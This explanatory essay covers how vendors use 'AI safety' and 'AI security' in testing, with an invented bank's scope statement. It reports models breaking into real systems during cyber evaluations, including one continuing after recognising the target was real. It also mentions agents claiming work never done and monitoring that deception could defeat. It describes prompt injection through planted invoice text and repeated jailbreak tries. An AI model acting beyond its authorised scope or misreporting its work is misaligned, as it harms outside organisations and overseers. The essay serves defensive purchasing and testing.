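In December 2025 Cisco published its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, which tries to cover both subjects in one system. Cisco defines AI security as ensuring accountability for AI and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and damage to their integrity. It includes accountability because AI agents increasingly act with people's permissions, and it wants their actions to be transparent, auditable and controllable. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

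The security part starts from attackers. Cisco lists 19 objectives an attacker might have, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 more specific variants, which it calls subtechniques. "Jailbreak", for instance, is an objective with one technique and five variants, one of which uses several agents working together. The safety part is a list of 25 kinds of harmful content in five groups:

- Cybersecurity and hacking: 2 kinds, such as malicious software.
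- Safety harms and toxicity: 16 kinds, from profanity to help with weapons.
- Integrity: 4 kinds, including invented facts and unauthorised medical advice.
- Intellectual property: 2 kinds.
- Privacy: 1 kind, covering personal, health and payment data.

The main text lists the 25 kinds of content separately from the 40 attack techniques, but the appendix treats "harmful content" as one of the 40 techniques and the 25 kinds as its variants. Harmful content is therefore one of the 40 techniques but 25 of the 112 variants, or 22%. A supplier that tested the other 39 techniques could truthfully report covering 97.5% of the techniques without testing any kind of harmful content.

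The appendix also lists all 25 kinds under an attacker's objective, which doesn't suit some of them. For example, the list includes invented facts, but a model can give a patient a made-up dose without anyone attacking it. Cisco acknowledges elsewhere in the document that harmful outputs don't necessarily result from attacks, but the arrangement could still mislead a tester who works through the framework one objective at a time and looks for an attacker each time.

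Bias is not among the 25 kinds, although Cisco's definition of safety includes the word "fairly". The list does include hate speech and social division, but a system can rank one group of job applicants below another without producing a hateful sentence. Cisco may have left bias out because it chose its categories partly by how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to detect. Unfair treatment often shows up only when somebody compares many decisions, so a filter that examines one sentence at a time can miss it.

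Cisco uses "AI Security Framework" as a short name for the whole document, including the safety part. If a supplier reported that it had tested the hospital's assistant "against the Cisco AI Security Framework", a reader who didn't know this would assume that the supplier hadn't tested for harmful content, while one who did might assume that it had. Both would need to ask which techniques and variants the supplier covered.

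Cisco also compares its framework with MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI), NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning, OWASP's lists of top risks, and the guidelines of large AI companies. It rates each "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven points, including content safety, security and supply chains. Cisco's own framework receives "yes" on all seven, while the four alternatives together receive three "yes" ratings out of a possible 28.

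Cisco presents these ratings as its own assessment and explains them in a second appendix. Some are reasonable, since a list of ten risks leaves others out. But four of the seven points match the design principles of Cisco's own framework: coverage of the whole life of a system, of several agents working together, of several kinds of data, and of attacks and content in one scheme. A company will usually come first when it compares itself with rivals on the features it chose to build. Cisco would probably not have a perfect score if the comparison included a row for bias. It also gives itself a "yes" for agents and tools, although it planned to publish a separate classification of threats to agents later.

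A "yes" in the comparison means that the framework covers a problem, not that any Cisco product prevents it. The framework is still a useful checklist because it makes a supplier's omissions easier to see, but the comparison is weak evidence that a buyer needs no other framework.

### How marketing blurs the terms

The jailbreak result is the easiest one to count twice. Suppose a supplier tries 1,000 jailbreaks on the hospital's assistant and 970 fail. The supplier can report this one measurement to the hospital as two reassuring scores, 97% for safety because the guardrails prevent harmful answers, and 97% for security because the attempts were attacks.

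Vendors' categories make this kind of double counting easy. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, it described "security and safety testing" as a single feature for finding prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour that breaks company policy, without saying which of these belong to safety. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that Dreadnode, another testing company, sorts the problems it finds according to both OWASP's security list and NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework. This helps customers who have to report against both, as long as they remember that two entries may describe the same attack.

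"Safety" can also mean only content filtering. Cisco's definition of safety includes fairness, transparency and reliability, but Cisco titles the safety part of its framework "AI Safety: Harmful Content Taxonomy". Its comparison with other frameworks has a "content safety" row next to "AI security" but no row for the rest of the definition. A reader who goes from the definition to the comparison could easily conclude that Cisco's framework covers all of AI safety.

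A narrow test can also be described in broad terms. Promptfoo describes its sample as evaluating "both safety and security comprehensively", but the sample contains three requests, only one of which concerns safety. The sample is meant to teach people to use the tool, and Promptfoo advises customers to test continuously and record the results over time, so nobody should treat the description as a claim about a finished product. The same description at the top of a report to the hospital's board would be seriously misleading.

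Some arithmetic shows how little a single passed test means. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 5% of its answers to requests of a certain kind. It will pass one test 95% of the time. If each answer is independent of the others, its chance of passing 60 tests in a row is:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

If testers get about 60 safe answers and no dangerous ones, a failure rate of 5% or more is therefore implausible for that kind of request. They would need about 300 safe answers and no dangerous ones to make a rate of 1% or more equally implausible. These figures apply only to requests that the testers draw at random, not to an attacker who searches for wording that gets a dangerous answer.

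Most of these examples look like confusion or the loose wording common in advertising. One case of honest confusion is in *AI Safety vs Security* (Rebholz, 2025), an article on Evoke Security's website. Rebholz quotes a research paper's definition of safety as the prevention of non-malicious failures, then gives as the "best example" ChatGPT's refusal to explain how to make a bomb or cook methamphetamine. That refusal matters most when the person asking means harm, so it is an example of preventing misuse, which the definition leaves out. Rebholz had nothing obvious to gain from the mistake, and he wrote the article to clear up the terms.

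Deception is a more serious charge. It would require something like a supplier telling a customer that a test covered accidental errors when the supplier knows it covered only jailbreaks. None of the vendors' statements above shows that. Trail of Bits complains of "marketing hype and exaggerated commercial messaging" that plays down the security of AI, but it doesn't name a company, and it was launching a competing service at the time. Confusion can cost a customer as much as deception, because either way the customer pays for a test that didn't cover what they believe it did.

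### Who is buying the testing firms

Since 2024, cybersecurity companies and AI developers have bought firms that test or monitor AI systems. The acquirers' announcements show how they use the terms "safety" and "security".

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, which it called "an AI security platform". *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, describes the product as adversarial tests for "security, safety, and other behavioral risks". The founders say that more than 350,000 developers have used it. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, once the deal closed.

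Promptfoo sells several of the services in the first table. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) lists Promptfoo tools that scan models for vulnerabilities, attack them, evaluate their answers, and control the connection between agents and outside tools. OpenAI therefore uses "security" for some work that others sell as safety.

The purchase also raises a question about independence, because customers use Promptfoo to test both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. Webster and D'Angelo say the tool will remain open source and keep supporting many models. Open code helps because outsiders can read and rerun the tests. It helps less with the choice of which tests to write next, which OpenAI will be able to influence. The Illinois rule against financial ties between auditors and developers applies only to audits the state requires, not to a testing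 tool that a hospital chooses for itself.

CrowdStrike's vocabulary has changed as it has bought other companies. In September 2025 it agreed to buy Pangea, which CrowdStrike (2025) called "a leader in AI security", for its prompt protection, a kind of runtime filter. A year later CrowdStrike (2026) opened a research laboratory for cyberdefence and AI safety and described AI safety as the industry's "defining problem". On 2 November 2026 it announced agreements to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the prices, but Otto cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode.

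Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents before customers deploy them, and ranks the problems it finds by severity. Fiddler tracks what agents decide and why, flags invented answers and changes in behaviour, and keeps records for auditors. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, presented the purchases as part of a move from security to safety. He wrote that security had meant keeping the adversary out and that safety was "the bigger opportunity", by which he meant letting AI run at full speed inside a business with a human in control.

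Kurtz's use of "safety" is close to the alignment and control sense, but he applies it to a company's everyday agents rather than to a threat to humanity. That usage suits Fiddler better than Dreadnode. Otto explains that an agent with valid login details and approved tools can still make bad decisions, ignore instructions or claim to have done work it never did. These failures can all happen without an attacker, so a company that sells only protection against attackers has a commercial reason to broaden its vocabulary. Dreadnode's chief executive, by contrast, says the best people to find failures "think like attackers", which describes security work.

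Some acquirers use other terms. In August 2026 Anaconda, which sells a platform for building AI applications, bought Enkrypt AI to add "security, governance and compliance", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, a deal that Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) lists under AI security. Opaque's technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it. The company doesn't test models, so a count of "AI security acquisitions" that included it would overstate how much testing capacity had changed hands.

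### The vendors' reply

Vendors have a reasonable defence for mixing the two terms, because attackers combine methods from both subjects. Cisco describes an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract confidential training data at the same time. Promptfoo similarly notes that a jailbreak can be the first step towards stealing data. Knostic describes a programming assistant that an attacker tricks into running destructive commands, and calls this both a safety and a security problem. The owner gave the assistant too much freedom, and the attacker could take it over too easily. A tester who covered only safety or only security would miss part of each attack.

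Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions could backfire. He objects to assigning one problem to "the bias side" and another to "the content side", because that can "get very out of control very quickly". He also worries that people will dismiss safety as censorship, when it includes work like keeping nuclear secrets out of models. HiddenLayer benefits if customers buy broad services, but his warning is plausible. If the hospital gave harmful content to one team and bias to another, an assistant that was curt and unhelpful only with patients who wrote poor English might not concern either team, since no single answer would break a content rule.

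The reply is a good argument for letting the same people test both subjects, but a weaker one for giving the results a single name, because testers can combine the work and still keep the findings separate. They could do this by checking, as Cisco suggests, whether various jailbreak methods can produce each kind of harmful content. Cisco's five variants of jailbreak and 25 kinds of content would make a grid of 125 cells. A security engineer could read the rows to see which attacks work, and the people responsible for patients could read the columns to see what the attacks produce. The grid would not cover questions from honest patients, because every cell starts with an attack.

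## Agreeing on definitions before buying an assessment

Buyers can get separate findings on accidents and attacks if they ask for them, but they need to settle what they mean by each before they sign. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Buyers rely partly on the name of a service when they choose one.
2. Vendors use the same name for different tests.
3. A system that passes one test may still fail another.
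4. The contract determines which tests the buyer gets.

If all four are true, a buyer who writes only "AI safety assessment" into a contract may pay for a test that doesn't address its main worry, and then rely on the result.

The first premise has the least evidence. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a system really behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks. This is an observation about the market rather than a survey result. A company with its own testers may also pay little attention to names.

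The differences between vendors' definitions support the second premise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the third by comparing AI testing with a staged bank robbery. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who talks an employee into opening the vault, it gives them personnel files instead, and lockpicks could spoil the test by making employees suspicious. The AI equivalent is a tool that tries to trick an AI office assistant into emailing confidential data to an attacker. CSET says the tool's results won't "entirely represent" the risk that the same assistant destroys the company's systems on its own. The word "entirely" is a fair qualification, because an assistant with very few permissions would do well in tests of both risks.

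The fourth premise is close to a matter of law. Testers who go beyond the limits a client has authorised may be committing a crime, and nobody pays them for extra work within those limits. A contract can let them change direction, but only if someone includes that term.

### Two objections

A buyer could avoid both words by listing the risks it cares about. That would solve most of the problem, and a good list is better than a good definition of "safety", but each item needs a cause and a test beside it. For example, "payments to the wrong account" could happen because an assistant confuses two people called Smith or because a fraudster planted text in an invoice. The two causes need different tests, and if the list doesn't specify them, a bidder can run only one and still tick the item. It is still worth defining both words, which takes only a sentence, because people tend to use them again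 after the testing, such as when somebody summarises the results for the board or an insurer asks whether there has been a "security incident".

The other objection is that fixed definitions miss attacks that involve both safety and security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a reason to take this seriously: a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once other software lets it carry out a long chain of actions, so a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own. They also warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically meet its commitments without fulfilling their purpose, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when problems emerge.

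A buyer can meet this objection by treating the definitions as a minimum. The contract could reserve a fifth of the testers' time for combined attacks that fit no category. This only partly answers the objection, because open-ended work has no pass mark and a lazy bidder could spend the time on whatever is easiest. A log of everything the testers tried would make that harder to hide.

### An invented bank with two bids

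In this invented example, a bank wants to release an assistant that reads customers' accounts and starts payments for them. It expects two million conversations a year and invites bids for an independent assessment.

Both bidders are honest and competent. One offers an "AI safety assessment". It will ask the assistant 3,000 questions drawn at random from the bank's records of customer enquiries, and have experienced bank staff mark the answers. It will also check for abusive or illegal content and run a standard set of jailbreaks. The other bidder offers an "AI security assessment", in which testers spend two weeks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and a penetration test of the bank's servers.

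| Failure | "Safety" bidder | "Security" bidder | A test that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee to an honest customer | Tests it | Misses it | Ordinary questions, marked by bank staff |
| It advises a customer in debt to borrow more | Tests it | Misses it | Ordinary questions, marked by a debt adviser |
| A customer jailbreaks it into writing abuse | Tests it | Tests it | A varied set of jailbreaks |
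| Text hidden in an invoice makes it pay a fraudster | Misses it | Tests it | Planted text in every kind of document it reads |
| An outsider reaches the account records through the bank's servers | Misses it | Tests it | A penetration test |
| It sends a payment twice after a connection fails | Misses it | Misses it | Simulated payments with deliberate faults |
| It shows one customer another's transactions by mistake | Misses it | Misses it | Many test accounts in use at once |
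| A criminal uses his own account to split stolen money into small payments | Misses it | Misses it | Simulated money laundering that breaks none of the assistant's rules |
| A caller posing as a police officer persuades a customer to move her savings | Misses it | Misses it | Known scams, with testers playing the customer |
| A new version of the model, installed a month later, refuses fewer requests | Misses it | Misses it | The same tests after every change |

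If the bank hires both firms, it will cover five of the ten failures and pay twice for jailbreak testing. Both firms will miss the other five. The safety bidder marks only what the assistant writes, so it won't notice a second payment if the written answer is correct. Neither firm will find a mix-up between customers, because the safety bidder uses a single test account and the security bidder looks only for outsiders who break in. The safety bidder leaves out the criminal and the bogus police officer because they act on purpose, and the security bidder leaves them out because they don't attack the assistant. Both firms test a single version of the model, so they will miss a failure that appears only in another version.

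The bank couldn't have worked this out from the titles of the bids, because the entries in the table depend on each firm's methods.

### What the bank could conclude from good results

Suppose the safety bidder finds no serious errors in its 3,000 questions. The calculation works as it did for 60 safe answers in a row. If the questions are independent and p is the assistant's true failure rate, the highest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence satisfies:

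(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer. If each conversation contains one question, a rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 failures in two million conversations. The true number could be much lower, or even zero, but the test is too small to show that. To bring the limit down to 20 failures a year, the bank would need about 300,000 questions without an error. Whether the larger test is worth paying for depends on how serious the failure is. It is easier to justify for payments sent to strangers, where 2,000 failures could be a disaster, than for fees quoted $2 too low, where they would be a nuisance.

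The calculation also assumes that the questions represent what customers ask. Suppose 1% of conversations come from people who manage an elderly relative's account. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of their questions, and even if all 30 were answered correctly, the failure rate for that group could plausibly be nearly 10%. The calculation further assumes that the questions are independent. If the bidder wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the 3,000 answers might provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise towards 3%.

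The marking can also be wrong. CSET found that more than half of the testing tools it examined used an AI model to judge the answers, and it found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgments were. If the bank's bidder used an AI marker that missed half of all failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be 0.2%, or 4,000 failures a year, even if the test found none.

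None of this applies to an attacker, who doesn't choose questions at random. Suppose the security bidder finds that a certain kind of planted text makes the assistant start a forbidden payment in 0.5% of tries. The bidder could describe this as 99.5% resistance. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

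At one try a minute, that would take less than three and a half hours. After about 600 tries, the chance is 95%. A real attacker might do better by learning from failures, or worse if every try fails for the same reason. If the bank blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, the chance of success per account drops to about 5%, but an attacker with 20 accounts again has a 63% chance.

By the same arithmetic, the testers would have had a 78% chance of never seeing this attack work if they had tried it only 50 times. The bank therefore learns very little from a report of "no successful attacks" that leaves out the number of tries.

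### Describing the assistant and its attackers

The bank's table contains whatever failures somebody happened to think of. The operational design domain that Khlaaf adapted from self-driving cars is a more systematic way to start. She proposes five categories, which the bank could fill in like this:

- Application: personal banking and payments, but no investment advice.
- People: account holders, relatives with authority to act for them, staff who approve large payments, and payees who appear in the records without ever having used the assistant.
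- Ways in: typed messages, uploaded invoices, payment references, and the software that connects the assistant to the payment system.
- Protected characteristics: age, disability, language and others that might lead to unequal treatment.
- Assets: money, account records, login details and the assistant itself.

Khlaaf wants assessors to go through every category, even where nobody sees a risk. She also wants a separate assessment for each intended use. If the bank later lets the assistant advise on mortgages, the bank would need a new assessment, even though the model would be the same.

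Her category for people includes the precise role of any human supervisor. She draws on a list of roles in which some supervisors correct errors, while others slow the process down or are there to be held accountable. Suppose a clerk at the bank approves 400 payments an hour. He has nine seconds for each, so he can't correct much. If the bank counts his approval as a safeguard, the testers should include him in the test.

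The method works better for cars than for AI assistants. A car can detect rain and disable self-driving, but a customer can always ask a banking assistant about her divorce. The bank should therefore also test the assistant with some requests from outside the domain, to see whether it declines them.

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which the assistant should work. It needs a companion document that covers people who want the assistant to fail. CSET calls this document a threat model and says it sets the bounds of a test, including how to judge the results. CSET's examples have six parts, which for the invoice fraud might read as follows. The system is the payment assistant, and its privileges are reading invoices and starting payments of up to $1,000. The person involved is a fraudster who can send invoices but can't log in. The vulnerability is that the assistant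 follows instructions in documents, the consequence is lost money, and a possible defence is to make the customer confirm each new payee.

"Threat model" needs a definition too. One of CSET's examples involves no attacker, only ordinary people who act on false legal advice from a chatbot. Many security engineers would call that a hazard and leave it out, so a buyer who asks for "a full threat model" can't be sure it will cover such cases.

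The testers' software can also narrow the scope unintentionally. CSET reviewed 23 resources for AI red teaming and placed the testing tools between two extremes. At one extreme, tools such as NVIDIA's Garak, which centres on prompt injection, run a fixed set of inputs. At the other, tools such as Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, let testers build their own tests but require them to supply the questions. A bidder who relies on a fixed tool can test only the threats the tool's makers had in mind, whatever the contract says. The bank can guard against this by asking bidders which tools they will use and what they will add to them.

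### Choosing a vendor

In February 2026 OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help buyers distinguish serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security, the good signs include findings that another tester can reproduce, attacks that span several messages, and people who check the most serious results. The warning signs include stock jailbreaks that a vendor passes off as its own, promises of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can explain.

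The criteria separate simple systems, such as chatbots that answer from company documents, from advanced ones that take actions. The bank's assistant starts payments, so the bank should use the criteria for advanced systems, even though the assistant looks like a chatbot. Help Net Security reports that, under these criteria, a vendor who examines only a model's answers misses the most important risks. The safety bidder in the example would fail on that point.

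usd AG's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) finds the guide useful but objects to the two classes, because even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also complains that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and looks at the AI in isolation from the websites, apps and servers around it. The company, which sells penetration tests, has an interest in that view, but the bank's table supports it. One of the ten failures involves a break-in through ordinary servers, and another starts with a broken connection.

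usd AG adds that German-speaking customers would call most of the services in the guide penetration tests, not red teaming. A bank in Frankfurt and its American parent company could therefore ask for the same work under different names.

The guide also suggests measures for vendors to report, including how often jailbreaks succeed and how often a system makes things up. Vendors measure the first by attacking the system and the second mostly by asking it ordinary questions, so a vendor could be excellent at one and have no experience of the other. The criteria can help the bank find a competent vendor, but the bank still has to decide which failures to worry about.

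### Asking how much confidence a result deserves

The bank bought access to its assistant's model from a supplier, so some of its risks depend on how that supplier works. Brundage and colleagues propose regular independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. Their proposal doesn't cover companies that only use such models, like the bank, but they argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

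They sort risks into four categories: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena". The last covers harm that comes from people's relationship with a system, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. This category is useful to the bank because it covers a failure that the table of ten leaves out. A customer with large debts may tell the assistant that he wants to die, and neither bidder would test how the assistant responds.

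The categories still depend on how terms are defined. Brundage and colleagues classify loss of control as unintended behaviour because no human intended it, even if the system pursues its own goal coherently. Somebody who treats an AI agent as a possible adversary would classify loss of control differently. Brundage and colleagues checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered all except those that involved other kinds of AI or caused no very significant harm. The second exception makes the check less useful to a bank, since a wrong overdraft fee would probably not count as very significant harm.

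They also propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which show how far a reader can rely on an audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditors rely on | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Largely the company's own statements, plus tests of one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
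| 2, moderate | Months | Mostly evidence they gather themselves | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks designed to work even if the company tries to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody knows about yet |

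In January 2026 they thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year and described the fourth as infeasible for now. Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, and would benefit if more companies bought audits. The scale is useful even to a reader who discounts their recommendations, because it requires auditors to state how much of the evidence came from the company under examination.

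Even a correct audit can mislead if a reader applies it to the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", and the bank could easily make one. The supplier might have a good report on its best-known model while the bank uses a cheaper version that nobody examined. The supplier might change a filter after the audit. It might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the report describes.

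### Tests that reached real companies

A scope statement must also specify what the testers may not touch. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests with Irregular, an Israeli firm that sells security assessments (Semafor, *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). OpenAI's case was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face.

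Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs in which a model got into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 runs after the news about Hugging Face. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The models were meant to break into a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models' instructions set no limits on where they could look.

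Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who checked 3,000 of the runs at random would have had an 88% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed the systems in scope. That is plausible for a model that mistook real computers for part of the exercise. It is less certain for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Twice it reasoned that the real company must belong to the exercise, which a clear list of targets would have ruled out. But at least one of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case knew that its task authorised only one server, so a buyer shouldn't rely on written limits without a technical barrier to enforce them.

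A contract should distinguish, as ComplexDiscovery does, between a model escaping its test environment and a model acting outside its task without escaping. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a case in which a model used fake identities to try to influence real software developers. The institute said the attempts failed and no model had escaped. A clause that mentions only escapes would not cover such a case.

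The affected companies learned of the break-ins late. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, and Anthropic notified the companies on 27 July. The two companies it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the incident held the main records and looked at them only after an unrelated event. It advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in the vendor's environment and spread to theirs.

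Responsibility is harder to settle. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told The Indian Express (*How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*) that his firm had made an error and that the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm wouldn't say whether other clients were affected, and that important questions about legal liability and disclosure remain open. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

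These disputes show why a liability clause shouldn't depend on an undefined label. Suppose a contract requires the tester to report and pay for any "security incident". Under the intent test, a break-in that no person wanted is a safety matter, so the tester could argue that the clause doesn't apply. A better clause would name the event, such as any contact with a system that isn't on the agreed list, whatever caused it. Even a good clause only divides the cost between the two parties. It normally can't limit what an outside company may claim, because that company never signed the contract.

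The bank's tests would be much less dangerous than Irregular's, which measured how well models could hack with their usual safeguards turned off. But the bank's assistant moves money, so a careless test could pay a real stranger. The bank would also need its supplier's permission before testers could attack the supplier's computers.

### What to put in the scope statement

OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers agree on minimum coverage in advance, test the configuration the organisation will use, and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also treats any untested category as a finding. Brundage and colleagues similarly want every audit report to list its exclusions, the reasons for them, and the changes that would make its conclusions out of date.

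The table gives a scope statement for the invented bank, based on these recommendations and the lessons from the incidents. Another buyer could choose different definitions and limits.

| Item | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| Terms | "Safety" means failures without an attacker. "Security" means failures that a person or an outside AI agent causes on purpose. |
| System | The assistant as customers will use it, including the model version, standing instructions, filters, payment software and permissions |
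| Use and users | Personal banking for account holders and authorised relatives, with no investment advice |
| Failures | The ten in the earlier table, and conversations in which a customer mentions suicide |
| Attackers | A customer with an ordinary account, an outsider who can send invoices, and a thief with a stolen password |
| Method | 3,000 random customer questions, 300 more from authorised relatives with separate results, and 600 tries of each kind of attack. People check a sample of any marks that an AI model gives. |
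| Results | Failure rates with 95% limits, the number of tries, and the steps needed to repeat each finding |
| Thresholds | A 95% upper limit of 0.1% for wrong fees. Any payment without the customer's approval is serious, however rare. |
| Open-ended work | A fifth of the testers' time for combined attacks, with a log of what they tried |
| Limits on testers | Invented customers, payments only to accounts the bank has created, and no internet access. Both sides check the isolation first, and a named person watches the tests and can stop them. |
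| Exclusions | Dishonest bank staff, whom another team investigates, and theft of the supplier's model, which needs the supplier's permission |
| Data | Who may see the results, when the testers delete them, and whether any other AI company receives them |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of any contact with a system outside the agreed list, whatever the cause. Both sides keep their records, and the tester pays for its own errors in setting up the tests. |
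| Expiry | The results lapse if the model, instructions, filters or permissions change. The bank then orders a new test of the affected parts. |

The bank can send this statement to both bidders and compare their prices for the same work. If neither can do all of it, they could bid together, or the bank could divide the failures between them. If the full list costs too much, the bank should move the failures it can't afford to test into the exclusions, so that readers of the final report can see that nobody tested them.
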